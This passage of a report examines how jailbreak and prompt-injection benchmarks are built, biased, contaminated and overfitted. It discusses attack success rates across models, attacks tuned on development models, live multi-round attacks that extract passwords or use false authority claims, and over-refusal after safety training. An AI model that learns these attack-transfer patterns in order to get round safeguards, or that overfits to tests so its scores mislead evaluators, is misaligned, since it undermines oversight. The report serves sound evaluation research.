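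The researchers attribute the writing bias to repetition. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeated the same phrases over and over. Gemini usually cleaned up its own broken texts somewhat better than the other models did.

Choosing varied texts brought the writing bias closer to zero. For GPT, the bias was −0.195 in the 50 most varied of its 200 texts and −0.296 in the 50 least varied. For Claude, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and −0.205. When the models also did the grading, variety made no significant difference for GPT.

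### Would the same thing happen in a security test?

Self-bias was strongest when the models wrote in languages they knew poorly. When they wrote the texts in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, it stayed within 0.15 of zero. The models also wrote and graded general chatbot questions. In English, the bias was −0.018 for Gemini, 0.005 for Claude and −0.205 for GPT. GPT's bias was almost the same in Korean and Bemba, so poor language skills can't be the whole explanation.

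Most science security items are in English, which suggests a small writing bias for some generators, but a hundred prompts about one laboratory technique may be as repetitive as the Bemba texts.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain, because a good translation shows ability, whereas a good response to an attack is often a refusal. An attack written in a model's own style might be easier for that model to detect and refuse, or it might be more likely to make the model comply. If a model refuses to generate items about pathogens, the benchmark will lack the attacks that this model resists best, and the model will look less safe than it is.

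Grading bias seems more likely to carry over to security benchmarks, since their judges also grade free text and often come from the same companies as the targets. GPT-5 graded its own replies in *SoSBench*, and GPT-5.5 did the same in Lee and colleagues' study. This doesn't prove that the scores are biased, but a second judge from another company would have made them easier to trust.

### Attacks tuned on GPT-5.1

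A benchmark can instead make the models attacked during its construction look too vulnerable. This happens in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large agent benchmark that simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal. An attacking agent had up to ten tries at each harmful goal against an agent running on GPT-5.1, and the benchmark's 3,876 attack tasks contain only attacks that worked. GPT-5.1 therefore has an ASR of 100%, which the researchers don't treat as comparable with the other models' figures.

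They then ran the same attacks on other agents. In an indirect attack, someone tampers with an honest user's data or tools, whereas in a direct attack the user is the attacker.

| Model | Agent software | Indirect ASR | Direct ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 40.0% | 51.0% |
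| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 17.7% | 28.9% |

The attacks generally transferred better to GPT and Gemini models than to Claude. The agent software explains some of the gap, since moving GPT-5.2 to OpenClaw cut the success rate of indirect attacks by 11 percentage points. Indirect attacks also succeeded less often against GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw than against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

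When all three models ran the finance tasks in OpenClaw, indirect attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 26.2% against GPT-5.2 and 34.9% against GPT-5.4. So the software can't account for the whole difference between Claude and GPT.

If the attacks mainly exploited weaknesses peculiar to GPT models, those models should have done worse than other models. But indirect attacks in finance succeeded more often against Gemini (60.0%) than against GPT-5.2 (40.4%) and GPT-5.4 (35.9%) in OpenAI's software. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacks transfer better to Gemini than to the GPT family. However, their direct attacks in finance succeeded less often against Gemini (22.0%) than against GPT-5.4 (30.5%) and GPT-5.2 (51.5%).

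In finance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the attacks and GPT-5.1 was the development model, so self-bias and fitting could both have made Claude look better than GPT. Ordinary code checked outcomes such as whether a payment had gone through, which rules out a biased judge. But with only one attacker and one development model, nobody can separate self-bias and fitting from a real difference in security.

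### Is Claude's lead real?

Evidence from another paper suggests that much of the ranking does not come from the choice of development model. *JailBound* (2026) tuned its attacks on a Qwen model rather than a GPT model and found the same order. The average success rate was 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.5% on GPT-4.1, and much lower on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper notes that filters around the commercial models, or differences in size, could also explain the pattern.

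A public competition provides better evidence because people attacked all the models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models with disguised names. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are older than most of those in the table above, but the results make it unlikely that Claude's lead came only from the choice of GPT-5.1.

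The organisers then turned the competition into a fixed benchmark, which changed the ranking. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model by a wide margin, but its ASR on the fixed set was 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%. Each model's test included the attacks that had already beaten it. There were more of these for models that were easier to beat, and only 44 for Claude Opus 4.5.

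Those 44 attacks were unusually powerful, working 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more general weaknesses. A builder who uses only weak development models may therefore get items that are useless for comparing strong models.

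### Leaving out a model family

Zhang and colleagues tested for family bias in their *Jailbreak Distillation* benchmark, which keeps prompts that work on four small development models. They removed the Llama models from that group, rebuilt the benchmark and retested other Llama models. They then did the same for Gemma.

| Family removed | Model retested | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
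| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

The largest change was 1.6 points, and the researchers found no evidence of significant bias. This is reassuring, but the test would have missed some kinds of bias. Three of the models had attack success rates above 90% and the fourth was at 7%, so a family effect would have been hard to detect. Testing a model that failed about half the time would have been more informative.

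All four rates fell, as expected if the original benchmark were slightly too hard on these families. But the researchers also found that benchmarks built with fewer development models are less effective in general, which may explain part of each fall. The table doesn't show how much the ASRs of unrelated models changed.

The rankings of all ten test models help here. The researchers compared the original ranking with each new one using Kendall's τ:

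τ = 1 − 2d / 45

Leaving out any one of the three model families changed the ranking no more than an ordinary rebuild of the benchmark did. Removing Llama gave a τ of 0.867, meaning that three of the 45 model pairs swapped order. Removing either Gemma or OLMo gave 0.911, or two swaps. The ordinary rebuild, which used none of the original prompts, gave 0.822, or four swaps.

### Why other attacks transfer badly

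Other researchers have found attacks that fit one model closely. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports success rates of 12.3% to 33.7% on the Gemma generation that the attacks evolved against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% on other generations. A lenient judge can hide this kind of fitting. An earlier version of the paper counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful transfer, which gave rates of around 50% for some generations.

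*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used an automated search to find text strings that redirected a small Qwen model. The strings tuned for single tasks worked 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on a larger Qwen model, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Attacks tuned on one model can work much less well on a closely related one. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tuned attacks on GPT-5-mini and delivered them through an agent's memory. With one memory system, their success rate fell from 85% on GPT-5-mini to 0% on GPT-5. With another, it fell only from 80% to 70%. GPT-5 may be harder to attack in general, but that wouldn't explain why the drop depended so much on the memory system.

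The most likely reason for the contrast with *Jailbreak Distillation* is that Zhang and colleagues used readable prompts and kept those that worked on several models. Prompts that exploit one model's quirks rarely pass such a filter. A benchmark builder who tunes attacks on a single model can't assume the same reassuring result.

### How to check a new benchmark

A builder who can't keep the compared models and their close relatives out of the construction can check each role separately.

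Changing which model acts as judge is the easiest check, because several judges can grade the same saved replies. If a model looks safer only when a judge from its own company grades it, experts can read the replies that the judges graded differently.

Rotating the generator takes more work because each model has to write items for the same seed goals. The builder can then publish a table of each target model's results on each generator's items. For example, three models could each write 100 items and then be tested on all 300.

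| Who wrote the items | ASR of Model A | ASR of Model B | ASR of Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model B | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Model C | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Across all the items, Model A has the lowest attack success rate, at 28.3%, compared with 31.7% for Model C. But Model A does better than Model C only on the items that Model A wrote. The fairest comparison of the two uses Model B's items, since neither of them wrote those, and there they tie at 35%.

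The builder should leave out each family of development models in turn, discarding the drafts tuned on that family and ignoring its results when choosing among the remaining drafts. If the builder has saved every draft's result on every development model, this requires no new attacks until the final retest.

The retest should also include unrelated models. If leaving out a model family lowers its members' ASR by 6 points and unrelated models' ASR by 5, only about one point of the family's drop comes from fitting to that family. The other five come from the benchmark becoming weaker overall.

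## How can generated items be kept from being memorised or overfitted?

Keeping the compared models out of a benchmark's construction protects only the first comparison. Once developers have seen the items, or trained models on text that contains them, the attack success rate (ASR) may fall only because the models have memorised the items or been tuned to them.

### Three ways a test wears out

Suppose the teacher's 50 prompts for testing the homework helper appear on a public website, and the company behind the helper copies that site into its training data. This is called contamination, which means that benchmark items or close copies of them are in a model's training data. If the company trains the helper until it refuses all 50 prompts, but pupils can still get the quiz answer with a different prompt, the company has overfitted the helper to the test. If every helper on the market refuses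 all 50, the test is saturated and can't be used to compare products.

Each problem can occur without the others. A test can become saturated because all the models really are secure, and a company can overfit to a test without ever seeing its items, as a later example shows.

*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, lists four forms of it. The training data may contain the exact item, a paraphrase, the document the item came from, or an online discussion of the benchmark. The paper also cites Magar and Schwartz, who found that a model can memorise an item without doing better on it.

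That finding matters in security testing because a leaked attack prompt alone, unlike a leaked exam answer, doesn't show a model how to respond. The ASR will probably fall if the training data pairs the prompt with a refusal, or if the model recognises the prompt as a test and responds more cautiously. It could rise if the leaked page shows another model complying.

### Refusing the words instead of the request

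*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested whether models refuse requests because they are harmful or just because they contain alarming words. Golchin and Wetter had a language model reword the requests in three public collections, removing openly alarming phrases but keeping the harmful aim. Another model judged whether each reply was both unsafe and practical.

| Collection | Average ASR, original wording | Average ASR, reworded |
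|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| *HarmBench* | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

AdvBench looks close to saturated in its original wording, since the ten models tested refused nearly every request. The reworded version shows that the models were still not safe against requests with the same aims.

This doesn't prove that the models had memorised AdvBench, because a model that had never seen it might also rely on alarming words as an easy clue. Some of the rewordings changed the setting as well as the vocabulary, so the judge may have overestimated how useful the replies would be to a real attacker. But a difference of more than 80 points is hard to explain by that alone.

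*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a similar drop for the safety filter Qwen3Guard-8B, which handled 91.0% of 1,300 public benchmark prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that the researchers wrote. They suggest that the filter may be overfitted to public benchmarks. However, the new prompts were also harder, because they hid their purpose in a professional context while the public ones were openly harmful. Including some openly harmful prompts among the new ones would have distinguished overfitting from difficulty.

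### One benchmark for training and testing

Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that developers overfit models to famous tests, but their own plan risks the same problem. They would collect the prompts that succeed against development models into a science benchmark, then use it as the "primary training and evaluation tool" for a safer model, with methods such as reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. They don't mention a separate test set. Without one, nobody could tell whether a model that refused the benchmark's prompts had become safer or had just learned those prompts.

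The obvious remedy is to train on a random half of the items and test on the other half. This works badly for generated items, because a generator writes several versions of each idea. The invented chemistry run began with five drafts for each of 20 concepts. If a builder splits those 100 drafts at random, the chance that a test draft has at least one sibling in the training half is about:

1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

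Draft 37, a request to hide failed measurements, could be in the test half while other requests to hide the same measurements are in the training half. The builder should therefore put all items about the same concept in the same half. The same applies to public collections, since Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items were nearly identical to another item.

The best evidence on this kind of leak comes from reasoning tests. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split a reasoning benchmark called MuSR into two halves of 125 problems. They trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on rewritten versions of one half. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, as high as on the half used for training. Its score on a related benchmark stayed at about 28%.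 That benchmark was a poor control because guessing would score about 24%, but the result suggests that the training improved Olmo's performance on MuSR more than its general reasoning.

This is a more serious problem for a benchmark builder than siblings, because the questions in the second half were different from those in the first. Olmo had presumably learned something all the questions shared, such as their structure. Splitting by concept is therefore necessary but may not be enough when one generator writes every question.

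Training on rewritten copies of half of MBPP, a set of programming problems, raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points. It also raised the score on a separate programming test from 55% to 67%, so some of the improvement on MBPP was probably real skill. On a set of logic puzzles, rewritten copies barely helped, and one kind made the model worse. None of the experiments measured refusals, so the size of the effect in a security test is unknown.

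To find out what training has achieved, a laboratory would need several test sets, each further from the training data than the last. The attack success rates (ASRs) in this example are invented, and every set starts at 50%.

| Test set | ASR after training | What the fall from 50% could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts used in training | 3% | The model has memorised the prompts |
| New wordings of the same concepts | 10% | It has learned to refuse those concepts |
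| New concepts from the same generator | 25% | It has learned the generator's habits |
| New concepts from different authors | 40% | It has become somewhat safer in general |

Under the Argonne plan, the laboratory would see only the 3%. The last figure is the best guide to what a new attacker would achieve.

The laboratory also needs harmless questions, because training on attacks can make a model refuse too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a small reasoning model with two versions that had extra safety training. Both versions refused every harmful request that was stated directly, but refused less reliably when they had to infer the aim from fragments. The original model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, while the two versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

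### How AILuminate hides its prompts

The simplest protection is to keep the test items private. The industry group MLCommons does this with AILuminate, a general safety benchmark. Version 1.0 has 24,000 English prompts in 12 hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Half form an official set that stays confidential, and half form a practice set for developers. MLCommons publishes 10% of the practice set and supplies the rest on request. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

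An appendix lists ways the benchmark could fail and records which safeguards MLCommons had adopted.

| Adopted for version 1.0 | Not adopted |
|---|---|
| Withholding the official prompts | Including marker data that would reveal training on the prompts |
| Barring suppliers from licensing the prompts to anyone else | Searching the internet for leaked prompts |
| Refusing to run tests on demand | Signed agreements with developers not to train on the practice set |
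| Adding new prompts and comparing results on old and new ones | |
| Retesting systems periodically | |

MLCommons also keeps its judge models secret. A developer with access to them could block every reply they would mark as unsafe, and get a perfect score without making its own model safer.

The split between the practice and official sets is the weakest part of this design. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, and its suppliers could write several variants of one seed prompt as long as the variants were not essentially the same. Variants of the same seed can therefore end up in both sets. A model trained on the practice prompts might do better on the official ones without being safer in general. The rules discourage such training and allow MLCommons to ban offenders permanently, but it would have to detect the training first.

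Drawing both sets from one pool should make them equally difficult, so a model that does much better on the practice set has probably memorised or overfitted to it.

### Who runs the test

A private prompt is no longer fully private once someone uses it. MLCommons tested some systems through their developers' online interfaces, so the prompts passed through computers the developers control. A developer could record them, either deliberately or through ordinary logging.

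A laboratory can avoid this with open-weight models by running them on its own machines. With commercial models, either the developer must hand over the model or both sides must trust a shared system. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of a shared system with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined and AVERI, testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment. If such systems work for larger models, they would remove the most serious weakness of private items.

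Third-party testing also limits how often a developer can test its models, which matters because a developer can overfit to a private test using only its scores. Suppose a company builds 20 equally safe versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate of 20%, and tests each on 500 private items. If the results vary independently, each has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the best-scoring version will look about 3 points safer than it is. MLCommons' refusal to test on demand therefore helps limit overfitting even when the prompts stay secret.

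Private testing mostly burdens developers with little money. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that it creates a bottleneck, disadvantages open-source projects and makes results harder to verify independently.

### Marker strings and new wordings

A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique sequence of characters that a builder puts in every copy of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. Testers can check whether a finished model can complete the string, which would suggest that the model trained on such a file.

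Markers take almost no effort to add, so a builder may as well use them. But they depend on developers' cooperation, and they are lost when someone copies a prompt into a forum post or paraphrases it. There seems to be little published evidence on how much contamination they prevent.

A statistical test can detect some contamination without a marker, because a model trained on a benchmark file tends to assign a higher probability to the items in their original order than in a shuffled order. *Excess Separability* calls the test statistically careful but notes that it misses paraphrases and items that entered the training data one at a time.

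Developers' filters also miss paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for text equivalent to the problems in two programming benchmarks, and found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a harder set. They then applied cleaning methods published by several AI companies. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents, and all the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

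Exact copies can also get past filters. At least 49.5% of the logic-puzzle test set appeared word for word in Olmo's training data, even though the model's developers had tried to filter out benchmark items. They have since corrected the error. Outsiders could find it only because the training data is public, so the finding isn't evidence that closed models are cleaner.

Rewording a leaked benchmark is therefore a weak way to protect it. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that shuffling answers and renaming terms often fails because models have trained on such variations before. Rewording is more useful for diagnosis, as in Golchin and Wetter's experiment. Even then, someone has to check that each new version contains the same harmful request and is about as hard to recognise as the original.

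### Items that a model can answer but not learn

Al-Lawati and colleagues (May 2026) instead propose publishing the benchmark in a form that models can answer but can't train on. This relies on a difference between how language models learn and how they reply.

To learn from a prompt, a model needs the text, because training consists of predicting each token from those before it. To reply to a prompt, it needs only certain numbers that it calculated while reading. These are the "keys" and "values" stored for every token in each of the model's L layers, and one more list of numbers, h, for the last token in the next-to-last layer. For each item, the builder would publish:

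(K⁽¹⁾, V⁽¹⁾, …, K⁽ᴸ⁾, V⁽ᴸ⁾, h, Y)

Here K and V are the keys and values, and Y is the expected answer in plain text. A model could write a reply from these numbers without anyone seeing the question.

Only the model that produced the numbers can use them directly, so a tester would have to convert them for any other model. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite research in which parts of different models worked together after a fairly simple mathematical conversion. They call on other researchers to develop and test the method, so laboratories can't use it yet.

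Storage is manageable. For Llama 2 7B, the keys and values for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, so a benchmark of 3,000 prompts with 100 tokens each would need about 150 gigabytes. Keeping 12% of the numbers, which the paper cites as enough to maintain performance, would reduce this to 18 gigabytes.

Other problems are more serious, especially for security tests:

- Other researchers have already recovered prompts from stored keys and values. Their attacks worked much less well on many newer model designs, but the people who publish hazardous items need more certainty than that.
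- A person with the original model might simply continue from the stored numbers with a request to repeat the prompt. The proposal would need a defence against this.
- A security item has a grading rule instead of one correct answer. If the rule says which dangerous details to look for, publishing it in plain text would reveal the hazard.
- An attack may depend on its exact wording. If translation blurs that wording, the attack may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the target's security.
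- The format fits poorly with conversations and agents, where each step depends on the last. These are the cases that most need new tests in science.

Commercial developers would also have to let testers feed numbers directly into their models, which ordinary online interfaces don't allow. For hazardous science items, having a trusted tester keep the prompts private looks like the better choice for now.

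### Rebuilding the benchmark

A builder who has a generator can also replace the items regularly. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that this protects a benchmark only briefly if the builder publishes each new set, because the replacements quickly end up in training data. Regeneration therefore works best when the builder also keeps the new items secret.

A benchmark rebuilt with new prompts may not measure the same thing as the old one. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the *Jailbreak Distillation* benchmark without any of the original prompts, the ranking of the ten test models stayed close to the original ranking, with a correlation of 0.822. Doubling the original benchmark to 1,000 prompts changed the order of only one pair of models, with a correlation of 0.956.

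For a complete replacement, 0.822 is a good result, but it comes from a single rebuild with the same seed goals, attack methods and development models. The researchers also tested the second version before any developer had a chance to train on the first, so a rebuild a year later would be a harder test.

If the generator stays the same, a model trained on this year's set may learn to recognise next year's, even when the wording is new. The same generator with the same instructions will tend to choose similar scenarios and phrases, as when Perez and colleagues' generator kept producing questions about being invisible. Screening items with the same development models will also let through attacks on the same weaknesses.

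Spiesberger and colleagues measured a similar effect with a more realistic amount of contamination. They mixed 500 rewritten MuSR problems into 9,500 ordinary training examples and trained three small models on the mixture. On the half of MuSR with no copies in the training data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. For one of the three, part of the difference was due to the clean model getting worse during training.

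So each rebuild should change more than the wording. A builder can replace the generator model, the development models, and some of the attack methods and concepts. This variety may also make the new set more effective, as Zhang and colleagues found when they added development models and attack methods, but the new scores are harder to compare with the old ones.

To check for overfitting, the builder could keep a small control set from a different source, such as 200 items written by scientists. If the attack success rate (ASR) on the generated items falls from 40% to 10% over two years while the ASR on the control set stays near 40%, developers have probably fitted their models to patterns in the generated items. Drafting new items takes little effort, but specialists have to check every new version, so their time is likely to limit how often a laboratory can rebuild the benchmark.

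### Linking old scores to new ones

Models can rank in the same order on two versions of a benchmark even if their scores aren't comparable. In Zhang and colleagues' rebuild, the prompts that worked on the most development models had already gone into the first set, so the second set was probably weaker. That could lower every model's attack success rate (ASR) without changing the rankings.

The next example uses invented numbers. A laboratory tests three models on version 1 of a benchmark. A year later it tests the same three models and a new one on version 2.

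| Model | ASR on version 1 | ASR on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 10% |
| D (new) | Not tested | 30% |

Model D is slightly less safe than Model B, since D scores 30% on version 2 and B scores 25%. Comparing D's 30% with B's published version 1 score of 40% would wrongly suggest that D is safer. Retesting the old models on version 2 reveals this mistake and also allows a rough conversion between versions. D's score is a quarter of the way from B's to A's on version 2, and the same position on version 1 gives D an equivalent score of roughly 45%.

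This works only if the old models are still available and unchanged. Companies retire commercial models and sometimes change them without changing the name, so the laboratory should include several open-weight models and keep its own copies. The laboratory also needs to use the same judge for both versions or regrade the old replies with the new judge.

The other method is to include some of the same items, called anchor items, in both versions. The laboratory can then compare Model D with the old models on those items even if it can no longer run the old ones. The anchors should cover the same hazards and attack types as the whole benchmark. With 100 anchors, an ASR of 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a useful comparison needs several hundred.

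Anchor items are the oldest in the benchmark and therefore the most likely to have leaked. Comparing a model's results on the anchors and the new items can reveal this. Suppose the old models have an average ASR of 40% on the anchors and 30% on the new items. If Model D has an ASR of 28% on the new items, the same 10-point gap would give it 38% on the anchors. If its ASR on the anchors is only 15%, which is 23 points lower than expected, it has probably learned them. The laboratory should then link the benchmark versions by retesting old models instead of relying on the anchors. AILuminate's comparison of old and new prompts serves a similar purpose.

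AILuminate's grades show how a score can change meaning even when the model stays the same. Each grade below the top one depends on a ratio:

S* = S(system) / S(reference)

A system's grade depends on S, its percentage of unsafe replies, divided by a reference percentage from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a "Good", and a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns a "Fair". A system with 2% unsafe replies would get a "Good" if the reference were 3%, but a "Fair" once better open models had brought the reference down to 1%. Ghosh and colleagues want the standard to rise over time in this way, but it means readers can't use the grades to tell whether a system has improved since an earlier version.

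### Attacks written during the test

Benchmarks can avoid fixed prompts by using live attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker might try to make the defender reveal a password or approve the wrong supplier, and ordinary code checks whether it succeeded. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

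Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

| Defender | ASR after one round | ASR after up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test with one attempt per scenario would have made all three look almost perfectly secure. The increase came partly from attackers seeing their earlier attempts, not just from having more of them. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, where every attacker had 15 tries, those that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none.

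To test how live attacks perform as a fixed set, Jain and colleagues then saved the attacks from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times against each model. The attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time on the model they had originally worked against, but only 11.8% of the time on the other two.

A third of the replays failed against a model that the attacks had already beaten, so luck contributed to some of the original successes, as it does in other filtered benchmarks. Results from a fixed set also depend strongly on which model its attacks were developed against. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A benchmark built from the attacks developed against Gemini would have made GPT-5.4 look much safer than it was in live contests.

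Live attacks therefore protect well against memorised wording, but developers can still overfit to the scenarios. Jain and colleagues have published theirs, and one of their experiments suggests how a narrow fix could improve a defender's score. They added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the overall ASR fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successful attacks fell from 23 to none. In a scenario about keeping a password secret, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both before and after. The paragraph is a sensible defence, but the overall ASR doesn't show that it helped in some scenarios and not in others.

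A science benchmark could combine the methods by keeping its scenarios private and running live attacks on them. The saved attacks would then be useful for checking whether an update to the same model has fixed a known weakness.

Live testing also uses more resources. Using all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, but took three times as many contests. The attacker's refusals also limit what it can find, which is likely to be a greater problem for pathogens than for passwords. Most individual comparisons rest on only five contests, so the small difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 means little.

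Attack cost may be easier to track over time than attack success rate on a changing set of prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. That figure doesn't depend on any particular prompt, although it will change as attack methods improve and prices fall.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

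Builders have a second reason to keep hazardous science items secret, because a good attack prompt could help someone get dangerous information from a real assistant. Chaturvedi and colleagues shortened the example prompts in their paper for this reason and offer the full versions on request. Yao and colleagues withhold their attack text altogether.

But secrecy also hides mistakes. Golchin and Wetter could find AdvBench's near-duplicates only because AdvBench is public. Chouldechova and colleagues were able to read the prompts they studied, so they could show that many supposedly harmful ones broke no rule. If a laboratory had kept either collection private, its ASRs would have looked just as precise, but outsiders could not have found the faults.

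A laboratory can allow some scrutiny without publishing its items. Outside specialists with no stake in the results could rate a random sample, and the laboratory could publish their verdicts along with a few examples from low-risk subjects such as research fraud. The specialists could later use digital fingerprints to confirm that the laboratory had not changed the items since the review.

A science benchmark can protect its items without hiding its results, so it should name the models and versions it tests. When MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, it reported that none of 39 systems had earned a security grade above "Good", but it removed the systems' names. The grades show that the test was far from saturated, but without the names they don't help a laboratory choose an assistant.

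Builders also need a policy for retired items. Publishing them would let other researchers check past scores, which seems reasonable for subjects like research fraud. Items about pathogens or toxic chemicals should stay private even after they are retired, because the information needed to answer them will still be dangerous.
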